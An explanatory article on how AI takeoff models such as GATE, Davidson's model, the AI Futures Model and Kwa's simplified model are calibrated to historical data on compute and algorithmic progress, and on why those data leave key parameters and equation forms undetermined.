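# Fitting AI takeoff models to historical data: what the past can and cannot determine

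## What does it mean to fit a takeoff model to history?

Developers make artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable mainly by training them with more computing power, or compute, and by finding algorithms that achieve more with the same compute. People have so far done nearly all the work of finding these algorithms, but AI systems now do a growing share. If they come to do most of it, each improvement could help produce the next. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating part of AI research to far exceeding human ability. The term also refers to the speed of this change.

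A takeoff model simulates an AI takeoff. Nobody has observed a takeoff to extrapolate from, so researchers write equations for how research produces progress and how progress changes research, then run them forward in time. The equations contain constants, called parameters, whose values determine whether the simulated takeoff lasts months or decades. Modellers often choose these values by calibrating the model, or fitting it to history, which means finding values that make the model reproduce the growth of compute, algorithmic efficiency and measured capabilities when it is run over past years.

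### From inputs to dates

To start a run, the modeller supplies the stock of AI chips, the number of researchers, the money that companies spend on research, and a rule for how each will grow. At each small time step, the program combines researchers, AI labour and the compute available for experiments into a single quantity, research effort. It uses research effort to calculate how much the algorithms improve, then uses the algorithms and compute to calculate how capable the best AI has become. An assumed curve, the automation schedule, turns that capability into the share of tasks that AI can do. A larger share means more AI labour, which enters research effort at the next step.

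The automation schedule can be very uncertain. In *GATE* (2025), a model from the research institute Epoch AI, AI can do every task in the economy once developers train it with the equivalent of about 10^36.5 arithmetic operations. Users can set this threshold anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41. GATE also extends the loop to the wider economy, where automation raises output and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research.

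A takeoff model produces a set of dates and speeds. Modellers usually run the simulation many times with parameter values drawn from a range, and report the median. For Tom Davidson's economist-style model, the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median date of 2045 for AI that could do all cognitive labour. It also gives a median of 3.6 years between AI that could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in producing goods and services and AI that could do all of them. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, gives a median of late 2032 for more than 99% automation of AI research, provided that compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates.

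These results depend heavily on the chosen equations and parameter values. Epoch AI warns users of GATE that its outputs depend on these choices and are not the institute's own forecasts. For example, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s once modellers update it for the faster growth in compute and algorithms since he built it.

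### The law of motion

At the centre of most of these models stands one equation for how algorithms improve:

dS/dt = δ · R^λ · S^(1−β)

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) traces it to the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995 to describe productivity in a whole economy. Others have since applied it to computer hardware, farming and medicine.

S is software efficiency, the compute developers needed for a given capability in a base year divided by the compute they need now. It equals 1 in the base year and 10 when developers need only a tenth as much compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at predicting text. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so on this measure S rose from 1 to 700. The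 left-hand side of the equation, dS/dt, is the speed at which S is rising.

R is research effort. The parallel-effort exponent λ determines how strongly the pace of progress responds to more effort at one time. Doubling the effort doubles the pace if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if λ is 0.5, because people who work side by side duplicate one another's results and spend time on coordination. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls this the stepping-on-toes effect, a term from economics.

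The difficulty exponent β covers the fact that easy ideas tend to go first, which economists call fishing out. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by S:

(dS/dt)/S = δ · R^λ · S^(−β)

The left-hand side is now the growth rate of software efficiency. With β at 0.5 and research effort constant, each doubling of S cuts the growth rate by about 29%, so steady growth requires ever more effort. The scale factor δ converts effort into growth, and its size depends on whether R counts people, dollars or something else.

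The literature writes the same law in several alphabets:

| Quantity | Symbol here | *GATE* | Erdil and colleagues | Ord | Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | S | S | A | A | A |
| Research effort | R | I (spending) | I | L (labour) | L, later R |
| Scale factor | δ | θ | θ | δ | omitted |
| Parallel-effort exponent | λ | λ | λ | λ | λ |
| Difficulty exponent | β | φ | β | β | β |

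From here on, r means the returns to research, λ/β, as it does in Erdil and colleagues' work. Ord uses r for 1 + λ − β instead.

### Effective compute and the feedback loop

An AI system's capability depends on training compute as well as software efficiency, and developers use more compute from year to year. Models therefore multiply training compute by software efficiency, S, and call the product effective compute. A training run with ten times the compute of an older one and algorithms five times as efficient has fifty times the effective compute. Under this definition, a gain in algorithms is interchangeable with an equal gain in compute. Cunningham and colleagues regard this as a misspecification, since much past algorithmic progress has helped mainly at large scale, but it gives modellers a single number to use in the automation schedule.

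The feedback enters through R. While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire and buy chips. Once AI can do the work of a researcher, more efficient software means that the same chips can run more AI researchers. Ord sets out the extreme case, in which all research labour is AI labour. The amount of labour is then the compute devoted to research, C, times software efficiency, so R = C · S. Putting this into the law of motion gives

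dS/dt = δ · C^λ · S^(1+λ−β)

and a growth rate proportional to S^(λ−β) as long as C stays fixed. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as S rises, and progress speeds up with no new chips and no new people. This is a software intelligence explosion. If λ is smaller than β, ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows, and progress slows. The same equation gives both futures, and the difference lies in two exponents that nobody can read off an instrument.

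### Measured, calibrated, judged

Modelers can set a parameter's value in three ways, and GATE's list of parameters includes a clear example of each.

Measurement means taking the value from direct observation, independently of the model. GATE, for example, calculates how much computation a dollar buys from the speed and price of the H100, a chip common in AI training. The H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second and costs around $40,000, so each dollar buys roughly 10^18 operations a year.

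Calibration means choosing a parameter's value so that the model matches a known series or rate. No one can observe the parameter δ in GATE. GATE assumes that software efficiency grows 70% a year and that spending on software research is $5 billion a year, sets λ to 0.14 and β to 0.32, and solves the law of motion for the δ that yields 70% growth, which is 0.0307. Because δ was chosen to reproduce that growth rate, the model's agreement with it is no evidence that the model is right.

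Modellers choose the remaining values by judgement. GATE needs an upper limit for software efficiency, and its documentation calls the value "highly speculative". An argument from image recognition suggests that algorithms could cut compute needs by about ten powers of ten, and a comparison with the human brain suggests twelve. Extending the trend since 2014 suggests that another four powers of ten are more likely than not. GATE uses a range from a factor of 50 to a factor of 100 million (eight powers of ten), so the first two estimates are above the top of its range.

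In practice the categories mix. GATE's value for λ starts from an estimate of 0.4 that Erdil and colleagues obtained from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose development is unusually well recorded. The modellers multiply this by 0.35 because more money does not buy proportionately more research labour, and they describe the resulting value as only weakly anchored to the chess estimate. An estimate from one field therefore informs a judgement about another, which is then used to calibrate δ. AI Futures Project says that data support only some of the parameter values in its own model and that the others are "intuitive guesses".

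### When the data cannot settle a value

Suppose a trader sells flour by weight and records each day's takings, but not the price or the weight sold. If one day's takings are £120, the price may have been £2 a kilo with 60 kilos sold, or £3 a kilo with 40. A year of flawless entries would not settle which, because each entry is again the product of two unknown numbers. Some forecasts don't depend on those numbers. If the weight sold doubles at the same price, takings double in either case. But if the trader raises the price by £1 and sells the same weight, takings rise to £180 in the first case and £160 in the second, so we can't forecast the new takings from the record alone.

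A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect data of the kind in question would determine its value. If a trader records only that some flour cost £120 in total, the price per kilo is not structurally identifiable. It becomes so if the trader also records the weight, because the price per kilo is the total divided by the weight. But suppose the scale is so inaccurate that when it reads 50 kilos, the true weight could be anything from 25 to 75. The price then lies somewhere between £1.60 and £4.80 per kilo. It is structurally identifiable, because perfect data would determine it, but not practically identifiable, because the available data do not. More or better measurements of the same kind can fix a practical failure, but a structural failure requires a different kind of data or an outside assumption.

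Equifinality is the condition that results: many sets of parameter values, or even different equations, reproduce the same record about equally well.

The law of motion has this property during balanced growth, when research effort and software efficiency each grow at a constant rate. For S to grow steadily, rising effort must speed up growth exactly as much as rising difficulty slows it. This fixes the ratio λ/β but not the size of the two exponents, because multiplying both by the same factor and recomputing δ leaves the simulated past unchanged.

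On GATE's figures, a growth rate of 70% a year requires a δ of 0.0307 if λ is 0.14, but a δ of about 0.00009, more than 300 times smaller, if λ is 0.4. If β rises in proportion to λ, both versions fit the same history of steady growth. They diverge if research effort jumps tenfold, as it might when AI takes over the work. The growth rate at first rises from 70% to about 97% a year with λ at 0.14, and to about 176% with λ at 0.4. Data from the steady years alone would give a modeller no grounds for preferring one version to the other.

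Real records are not perfectly steady, and their irregularities carry some information about λ and β separately, but often too little. As a minimal test for any measure of research effort, Erdil and colleagues suggest checking whether the law fits the data significantly better with that measure than with λ set to zero, which would mean that effort has no influence on progress. They report that in many practical cases no available measure passes. The natural reading is that the data are too short and too noisy to show the effect of research, which is a practical failure of identifiability.

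The same doubt applies to the form of the equation. Ord points out that raising S to a power is a convenient choice modellers inherited from economics. If the speed of progress were instead proportional to S times its logarithm, S would still eventually outgrow every exponential, but it would never become infinite at a finite date, whereas with any power above one it does. The two curves can be very close over a modest range of S.

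### A fit to human research, a forecast of AI research

These problems would affect any model with more parameters than its data can support. But the central difficulty with takeoff models is that modellers fit them to years in which people did nearly all the research and use them to forecast years in which AI does it.

The λ estimate of 0.4 from Stockfish describes how progress on a chess program responded to more human labour. A GATE run still uses the exponent derived from it after AI has automated every task. A million copies of one AI model might duplicate one another's work far more than a few thousand people do, since they would tend to have the same ideas, or they might coordinate better. Records of human teams offer little help in deciding which is more likely.

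Cunningham and colleagues state the assumption needed to apply a model fitted to human research to AI research. They combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute into a single quantity, R, and assume that these inputs affect algorithms only through R. A given amount of R then has the same effect regardless of which inputs supply it, so data on human researchers can calibrate the effect of AI researchers. This is a reasonable starting point, but the historical data contain too few cases of AI doing research to test it.

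Their calibration also relies on balanced growth. They think this is a fair benchmark for the past because algorithmic progress has been smooth, but they do not expect it to hold if AI's own contribution pushes progress off the steady path. The inputs may have begun to shift. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. They found no public data on how much any AI company spends on such work.

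## How do the main models use the historical record?

Four takeoff models have enough published documentation to trace where most of their numbers came from. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, from 2023, is now mainly of historical interest, and GATE follows the same design. The AI Futures Model appeared in December 2025, with revisions in April and August 2026. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR reduced the AI Futures Model to a much smaller model. All four contain a version of the law of motion and combine values fitted to data with values borrowed from other sources and values set by judgment.

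### Thresholds taken from the brain

Past data show how fast effective compute has grown. To forecast a date, a modeller also needs to know how much effective compute AI needs to do all the relevant work, and no past series contains that number. Davidson based it on a comparison with the human brain. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the forecasting group AI Futures Project introduced their own model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which traces the brain comparison to a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra. She estimated how much compute it would take to train a human brain, allowed for better algorithms, and arrived at a median date of 2050.

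Davidson added the feedback from automation. He split software and hardware research into many tasks and forecast the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of them and AI that can do all of them. The speed of takeoff depends heavily on the width of this gap. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a gap of four powers of ten would take four years to cross and a gap of two would take two years, not counting any help from AI itself. The data available in 2023 were a poor guide to the width because AI had automated so few research tasks by then.

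Davidson's model used the historical record to set the growth rates of compute and algorithms. Modellers could later update those rates from data, but they still had to set the threshold and the gap by judgement.

GATE's threshold for full automation has the same origin. *GATE* fits δ to a growth rate taken from other studies, which find that the compute needed for a given benchmark score halves every 9 to 16 months. GATE's figure of 70% a year, compounded continuously, amounts to a halving about every 12 months and gives a δ of 0.0307. A halving every 9 months would give about 0.041, and one every 16 months about 0.023. The halving time is the best-documented fact about past algorithms, but the range of estimates leaves δ uncertain by a factor of 1.8, even if λ and β are exactly right.

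GATE also takes from earlier research an estimate of how much extra compute for running an AI system can replace compute for training it. Villalobos and Atkinson found in 2023 that using 10 to 100 times more running compute can replace about a tenfold increase in training compute. At the upper end of that range, a system trained with 10^30 operations needs 100 times the usual running compute to match one trained with 10^31. Their review also found that this substitution stops after a few powers of ten, so GATE also needs an upper limit for it.

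### From a trend by date to a trend by compute

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues replaced the brain comparison with AI's record on coding tasks. Their threshold is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. They use METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR plots time horizon against release date, and the simplest forecast extends the trend until the horizon is long enough for an Automated Coder.

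A line drawn against dates continues only if whatever drove it continues. Chip production, investment and hiring could slow and bend the line down, and AI's help with research could bend it up. The authors therefore want time horizon as a function of effective compute, because their model can then speed effective compute up or slow it down. Brendan Halstead, one of the authors, outlined the procedure in the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*:

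1. Estimate how fast time horizon is growing. In December 2025 the authors' median was a doubling every 5.5 months.
2. Run the model with AI's contribution to research switched off. This "human-only" run gives an amount of effective compute for each date.
3. Match up the dates, so that each time horizon goes with an amount of effective compute instead of a release date.
4. Extend the new trend to the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need. The effective compute at that point is the threshold.
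5. Draw the automation schedule for coding, an S-shaped curve, so that it reaches 100% at the threshold and agrees with the authors' estimate of how much AI helps programmers today.

They then run the whole model with AI's contribution switched on, and the Automated Coder arrives when effective compute reaches the threshold.

Step 4 depends on a number that METR has never measured. Suppose AI can now do one-hour tasks 80% of the time, its time horizon doubles every 5.5 months, and effective compute grows tenfold a year in the human-only run. Each tenfold increase in effective compute then brings about 2.2 doublings. Reaching a time horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, would take 11 doublings, or five tenfold increases. Reaching 125 working years would take 18 doublings, or eight tenfold increases.

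Both figures are the authors' own judgements. Lifland's estimate was about 125 years. Kokotajlo's was three years, which he cut to one in April 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, had impressed him, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In the example, their disagreement amounts to a factor of more than a thousand in effective compute. The gap is smaller on the curve the authors prefer, where each doubling is easier than the last, but how much easier is also a judgement, and the results are very sensitive to it.

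Step 2 originally treated today's pace of progress as the pace people would have managed alone, an approximation that grew worse with time. If AI already helps, effective compute is growing faster than it would in the human-only run, so each doubling of time horizon requires more effective compute than step 3 implies. This makes the estimated threshold too low and the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder too early. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead corrected this in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

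### Quantities with no historical series

Kwa, who summarised the AI Futures Model after discussing it with its authors, gives research effort as the product of experiment throughput and research taste. Experiment throughput combines coding labour with experiment compute. Research taste is skill in choosing experiments and learning from them. Diminishing returns apply to the inputs separately, with an exponent of about 0.5 on coding labour and 0.65 on experiment compute, rather than through a single exponent λ on the whole of R.

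To set the constants in experiment throughput, the authors ask hypothetical questions about human researchers, such as how much progress would slow with a tenth of the experiment compute, or how fast it would go with unlimited coding labour. Their 90% range for the second answer is 2 to 201. They can then solve for constants that reproduce the answers they chose. Epoch AI solves for δ in the same way, but it fits δ to a measured rate, while these constants are fitted to opinions.

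Research taste is harder still, because there is no historical data on it. The authors estimate that the best human researchers get 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. For AI, they looked at how quickly systems had moved through the range of human ability on other measures, and assumed a similar speed for taste. In August 2026, Lifland raised his estimates of both this speed and the best researchers' advantage, based on a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research.

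These values decide whether progress can accelerate through better taste alone, without more compute or better coding. If taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute, then with compute fixed

(dS/dt)/S ∝ S^(m−β)

and each doubling of research speed takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before. With the median values of 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, the factor is 1.2, so doublings take longer and longer. In 38% of the simulations m is larger than β and they take less and less time. The outcome depends on which of two similar numbers is larger, and one of them comes from an analogy with other skills.

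### Uplift and revenue as substitutes for time horizon

The August update offers two other ways to find the threshold. The preferred one uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI raises the output of programmers at AI companies. The first model of it has only three parameters and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, and gives a date of May 2028.

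There is little data behind these numbers. A METR study found uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff gave an average of 4. If Kokotajlo's other two values stay the same, a starting uplift of 1.04 gives a date of spring 2030, and 4 gives September 2027.

The same Anthropic surveys show uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one doubled about every two months. Mythos Preview, Anthropic's newest model in the survey period, was ahead of the company's usual trend, and adjusting for this lengthens the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo uses five months, partly in deference to colleagues who have the impression that uplift grows more slowly.

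In the full model, the automation schedule for coding has three adjustable features: its value at today's capability, its shape, and the capability at which an Automated Coder arrives. Today's uplift fixes the starting value. The modelers set the capability required for an Automated Coder either by extrapolating the time horizon trend or by specifying how fast uplift is growing now and reading off where the curve reaches full automation.

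For revenue, they fit an exponential curve relating the leading AI developer's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per AI model that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. Revenue has so far risen tenfold for every 15 ECI points. They still have to guess how much a company would earn when it had just built an Automated Coder, and to allow for other causes of revenue growth, such as companies using a larger share of their chips to serve customers.

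All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which he takes as a reason for somewhat more confidence. This is a weak reason because the same person chose the required time horizon, the required revenue and today's uplift, and the authors acknowledge that they may have unintentionally favoured values that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing, although Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters. The three methods also share one simulation of how effective compute grows, so a mistake there would move all three dates together.

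### Eight parameters in place of 33

Kwa counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and uses eight in his own. He admires the attempt to model takeoff in detail and thinks some complexity is unavoidable. But a model with many parts can be more sensitive to its assumptions, and it is easier to overfit and harder to understand. He also thinks time horizon is too poorly defined to be so central to the forecast.

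His model, as METR published it, consists of two equations:

dS/dt = (L/(1−f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−v·(ln(C·S) − ln E)))

L is human research labour, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks AI cannot do, so when f is one half, each remaining task gets twice as many people. The exponents α and ζ give the returns to labour and compute. In the second equation, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v determines how quickly f rises with effective compute. AI never does every task in this model, and Kwa treats taste and coding as a single skill.

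He describes the values as educated guesses, drawn from other models and asking around. He assumes that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026. AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks, which implies an uplift between 1.33 and 2. Until 2029, research labour doubles and compute grows 2.6-fold each year, and then both slow down. Labour accounts for 12% to 35% of the sum of α and ζ, which is between 0.8 and 1. β is between 0.3 and 1.

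Kwa concludes that the AI Futures Model's results survive simplification fairly well, since his median for 99% automation also falls in the early 2030s. This agreement suggests that the 25 parameters he removed have little effect on the date, but it is poor evidence that the date is right, because he took many of his values from the model he was simplifying.

The AI Futures team gives other reasons for building a detailed model. A forecaster who relies on intuition also has views about chip supply, hiring and diminishing returns, and writing equations makes those views explicit so that others can change them. A quantitative model also shows which disagreements matter. When someone complained about the number of parameters, Halstead replied that a handful of them drive most of the results, and the website gives those five the main sliders. The detail also lets the team simulate what happens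 after AI has taken over coding. Kwa's model stops before that stage, and he estimates that modeling taste alone would require about six more parameters.

### How many facts the record supplies

A steady exponential trend gives modellers two numbers to fit, a level and a growth rate, however many data points it contains. They have such trends for training compute, experiment compute, researcher numbers, software efficiency, time horizon, ECI and revenue, and they also have a few estimates of uplift. But the level often only sets the units, as when S equals 1 in the base year. The series also overlap, because time horizon and ECI are measured on many of the same AI systems, and researchers infer software efficiency from compute and performance. The AI Futures Model calculates ECI as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, matched to a current score of 161 and current growth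 of 15 points a year, so ECI cannot serve as a separate check on effective compute in that model.

Counted generously, the historical record provides about ten independent facts for estimating 33 parameters. Changes in the pace of progress could add more, but they can be interpreted in several ways. Kokotajlo notes that the faster progress since 2024 might be the start of an accelerating trend or the result of a one-off expansion of reinforcement learning, in which developers train AI by rewarding success at tasks.

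Even Kwa's model has eight parameters, more than the number of facts that bear on them. The historical record gives fairly direct evidence on four of them, which are the growth of software efficiency, labour and compute, and the share of tasks AI can do now. It leaves open the other four, which are β, the two quantities that determine α and ζ, and the speed of automation.

Kwa could use history to narrow these ranges further by tying the parameters together. In his model, leaving automation aside, growth is steady only if β times the growth rate of S equals α times the growth rate of labour plus ζ times that of compute. With α and ζ in the middle of his ranges, β must be about 0.5. Kwa instead draws β independently of the other parameters. With β at 1, growth in software efficiency would fall from fivefold a year to less than threefold within twelve months, and with β at 0.3 it would rise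 to nearly eightfold. A modeller who believed that progress had been steady up to 2026 would have reason to reject both values.

The table shows where the main values in the four models come from.

| Model and parameter | Data used | Fitted or judged |
|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model: effective compute for full automation | Cotra's estimate of the compute needed to train a human brain | Borrowed |
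| Full Takeoff Model: gap between 20% and 100% automation | No direct data | Judged |
| GATE: δ | Halving times of compute requirements, research spending | Fitted, for given λ and β |
| GATE: λ | Labour and progress on the Stockfish chess program | Borrowed, then adjusted by judgement |
| GATE: exchange rate between training and running compute | Villalobos and Atkinson's review | Borrowed |
| AI Futures: doubling time of time horizon | METR's measurements | Fitted, then adjusted by judgement |
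| AI Futures: time horizon of an Automated Coder | No direct data | Judged |
| AI Futures: coding uplift today | Staff surveys, METR's study, private estimates | Judged from conflicting data |
| AI Futures: trade-off between coding labour and experiment compute | Answers to hypothetical questions | Judged |
| AI Futures: growth of AI research taste | AI's progress through the human range on other measures | Judged by analogy |
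| Kwa: growth of software efficiency | Existing estimates of algorithmic progress | Borrowed |
| Kwa: α, ζ, β and v | Other models, colleagues' opinions | Judged |

### Five years from a change of equations

Drawing parameter values from a range accounts for uncertainty about the values but not about the equations. The AI Futures Project provided an unusually clear measure of how much the equations matter when it replaced the model behind *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario.

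The older model, with Lifland's median values, predicted a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, in January 2027, or in September 2028 if time horizon grew only exponentially. The new one predicted December 2031. The authors describe the result as a shift of roughly three to five years in their median for full coding automation. They attribute more of it to better modelling than to new evidence, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides up the five-year version:

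- Less help from AI before the superhuman coder arrives accounts for about two years.
- Treating experiment compute as an input to research accounts for about one year.
- Slower projected growth in compute and staff accounts for about one year.
- New parameter estimates account for about one year, of which 0.6 came from measured 80% time horizons growing more slowly than the authors had expected.

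New measurements explain about an eighth of the shift. The largest contribution came partly from a term missing from the older model. Its authors had assumed, without noticing, that software efficiency does not get harder to improve. Under that assumption, if AI doubled the output of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever.

Both structures can fit the same historical record. Suppose that software efficiency has doubled every year. One explanation is that constant research effort produces this growth. Another is that research effort has also doubled every year, but rising difficulty has offset the increase, as happens in the law of motion when λ and β both equal 1. If AI then causes a one-time, permanent doubling of research output, software efficiency after five years is 1,024 times its starting value under the first explanation and 63 times under the second. Without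 AI, it would be 32 times its starting value under both.

Records of software efficiency alone cannot distinguish these accounts. Adding good records of research effort could, because the first account requires constant effort and the second requires effort that doubles every year. Equifinality of structure is harder to notice than equifinality of parameter values, because a modeller who leaves β out of the equations will not vary it in simulations or see that it is uncertain.

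The two models also estimated uplift differently for AI between today's level and a superhuman coder. In the older model, AI halfway there, measured in powers of ten of effective compute, gave the square root of the final uplift, or about 3.2 if the final uplift were 10. A model that counts automated tasks can give much less, since automating half the tasks at most doubles the speed when people still have to do the other half. Both curves fit data from years when uplift was close to 1. About half of the difference at the halfway point came from a programming bug, and the rest came from the choice of curve.

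In the median takeoff of the *AI 2027* model, with compute fixed, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the new model, the corresponding figure for gains in taste alone is 1.2, so each doubling takes longer than the last. The authors attribute most of this reversal to their estimate of how quickly AI improves at taste, a rate that had no explicit parameter in the older model.

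New data can still change the forecast dates. By April 2026, METR had revised its measurements and added new AI systems, and time horizon had kept growing at the faster pace seen since 2024. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Part of Kokotajlo's change came from lowering the time horizon he thought the Automated Coder would need. Three months of unexpectedly fast progress undid perhaps a third to a half of the delay that the remodelling had added.

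A wide range in a simulated forecast gives little protection against errors in the model's structure. The new model assigns only a 9% probability to a superhuman coder arriving before the older model's median date. In December 2025, Lifland adjusted his own median for the Automated Coder by hand, from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and for data shortages, which the model leaves out.

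The August update corrected another such omission. Until then, every software improvement in the model took effect at once, although developers have to train a new AI system before they benefit from most of them. Adding the training run made takeoff somewhat slower, and the update says there might be similar things its authors had not yet thought of. Kokotajlo had said in December 2025 that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more, at that stage, than evidence about the parameters, and that he expected little evidence on takeoff speed in the following year.

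## Can past data separate better algorithms from more compute?

All four models need a growth rate for software efficiency, which modellers take from published studies of past progress. This rate is less safe than it looks, because nobody has ever observed software efficiency. Developers know how much compute they put into a training run, and benchmarks measure how capable the resulting model is. Researchers estimate how much of the gain in capability the extra compute would have produced alone, and attribute the rest to better algorithms.

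Economists measure technical progress in much the same way, as the growth in output that extra labour and machinery cannot account for. They call it the Solow residual, and Cunningham and colleagues draw the comparison. A residual includes the effect of everything that isn't measured separately. If a company buys better training data, adds another round of training after the main run, or lets its AI compute for longer before answering, capability rises but the compute figure for the main run does not. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) raises the possibility that better data explains most software progress, in which case "algorithmic progress" would be the wrong name for it.

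The contents of the residual matter because a takeoff forecast assumes that AI systems doing research will produce more of them. These systems can presumably design better training methods without input from outside the data centre, but it is less clear that they can replace the human experts whom companies pay to write training material. A single growth rate for S does not show how much past progress came from each source.

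### Two trends that rise together

Subtracting the effect of compute from total progress requires knowing how much extra compute improves capability when the algorithms stay the same. The record of leading AI systems doesn't show this directly, because each year's systems have used both more compute and newer algorithms than the previous year's. A line drawn through them shows the combined effect.

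Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, look for the missing comparison inside families of AI systems. Their paper introduced the method behind the ECI. It places 179 systems on one capability scale, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. Some of these systems belong to families that share algorithms and data but differ in training compute. Within a family, the slope of capability against compute gives k, the capability gained each time compute rises by a factor of 2.72 (one unit of natural logarithm). With T for training compute, the growth of software efficiency is then

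growth of ln S = (growth of capability)/k − growth of ln T

On their scale, the capability of the best systems has risen by about 0.55 points a year, while training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year. With their average k of 0.168, the formula gives a 5.9-fold annual gain in efficiency, close to their central estimate of 6.

But Ho and colleagues had enough data for only three model families, all versions of Meta's Llama, and the slopes differ. The same growth in capability and compute implies an efficiency gain of 3.5-fold a year with Llama 2's slope (k = 0.20) and 22-fold with Llama 3.1's (k = 0.12). Both values reproduce the history of the leading systems exactly, because the formula attributes to algorithms whatever capability growth compute doesn't explain. They are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 slope but found no strong reason to exclude it. Across the three families, their estimates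 range from 1-fold a year, which means no progress, to 50-fold.

Errors in the compute figures cause errors in the estimate of algorithmic efficiency. If training compute has grown 9-fold a year since 2024 but a researcher assumes 4.5-fold, the estimated annual efficiency gain will be twice as large as it should be. Cunningham and colleagues say that data on training compute since 2024 are scarce, that existing estimates are uncertain, and that developers have published little about how performance scales with compute in reinforcement learning. The data are therefore weakest for the years in which AI began to contribute noticeably to research.

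### From twofold to tenfold a year

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) provides the estimate that modellers have used most. It covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and finds that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of nearly 3 a year. Other researchers often quote the total, a 22,000-fold gain over the period. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports Parker Whitfill's argument that this total may be about ten times too high, because compute and measured efficiency rose together in the data. Spread evenly over eleven years, a correction of that size lowers the annual gain only from 2.5-fold to 2-fold.

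Studies of this kind usually measure how well a language model predicts text, which is not a close measure of its ability to do research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) applies the same subtraction to METR's time horizons, which also reflect improvements made after the main training run. It measures the slope in two model families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and finds that 1% more compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45%. This implies that efficiency improves 3.5-fold a year. The data points level off somewhat at the top of the range. If extra compute does yield less at larger scales, the subtraction attributes more of the progress to algorithms.

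Cunningham and colleagues list a higher figure from Anson Ho's 2026 essay for Epoch AI, about 10-fold a year across all the stages that produce a finished AI system. Ho warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

| Source | What researchers compared | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Performance of 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
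| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmark scores, slope from three Llama families | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons, slope from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 | 3.5-fold | 1.9 to 37 |
| Epoch AI | The whole stack | 10-fold | – |

Some of the spread reflects real differences in what the researchers measured. Gains from training after the main run count toward the whole stack but hardly toward text prediction. The estimates also depend on which systems researchers track. When Ho and colleagues track the systems with the best algorithms for their compute, instead of the most capable systems, their central estimate rises from 6-fold to 9-fold.

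The disagreement matters for takeoff. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) simulates whether software alone could sustain an acceleration, using six uncertain inputs. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, compared with 24% for learning the other five inputs together.

### What a 46% share means

According to Tadepalli, Whitfill and colleagues attribute 46% of the growth in time horizons to algorithms, with a range of 31% to 71%. The share follows from their estimate of efficiency growth. The natural logarithm of a 3.5-fold annual gain in efficiency is 1.27, that of a 4.5-fold annual increase in compute is 1.50, and 1.27 is 46% of the sum. The same calculation with the ends of their confidence interval gives the range.

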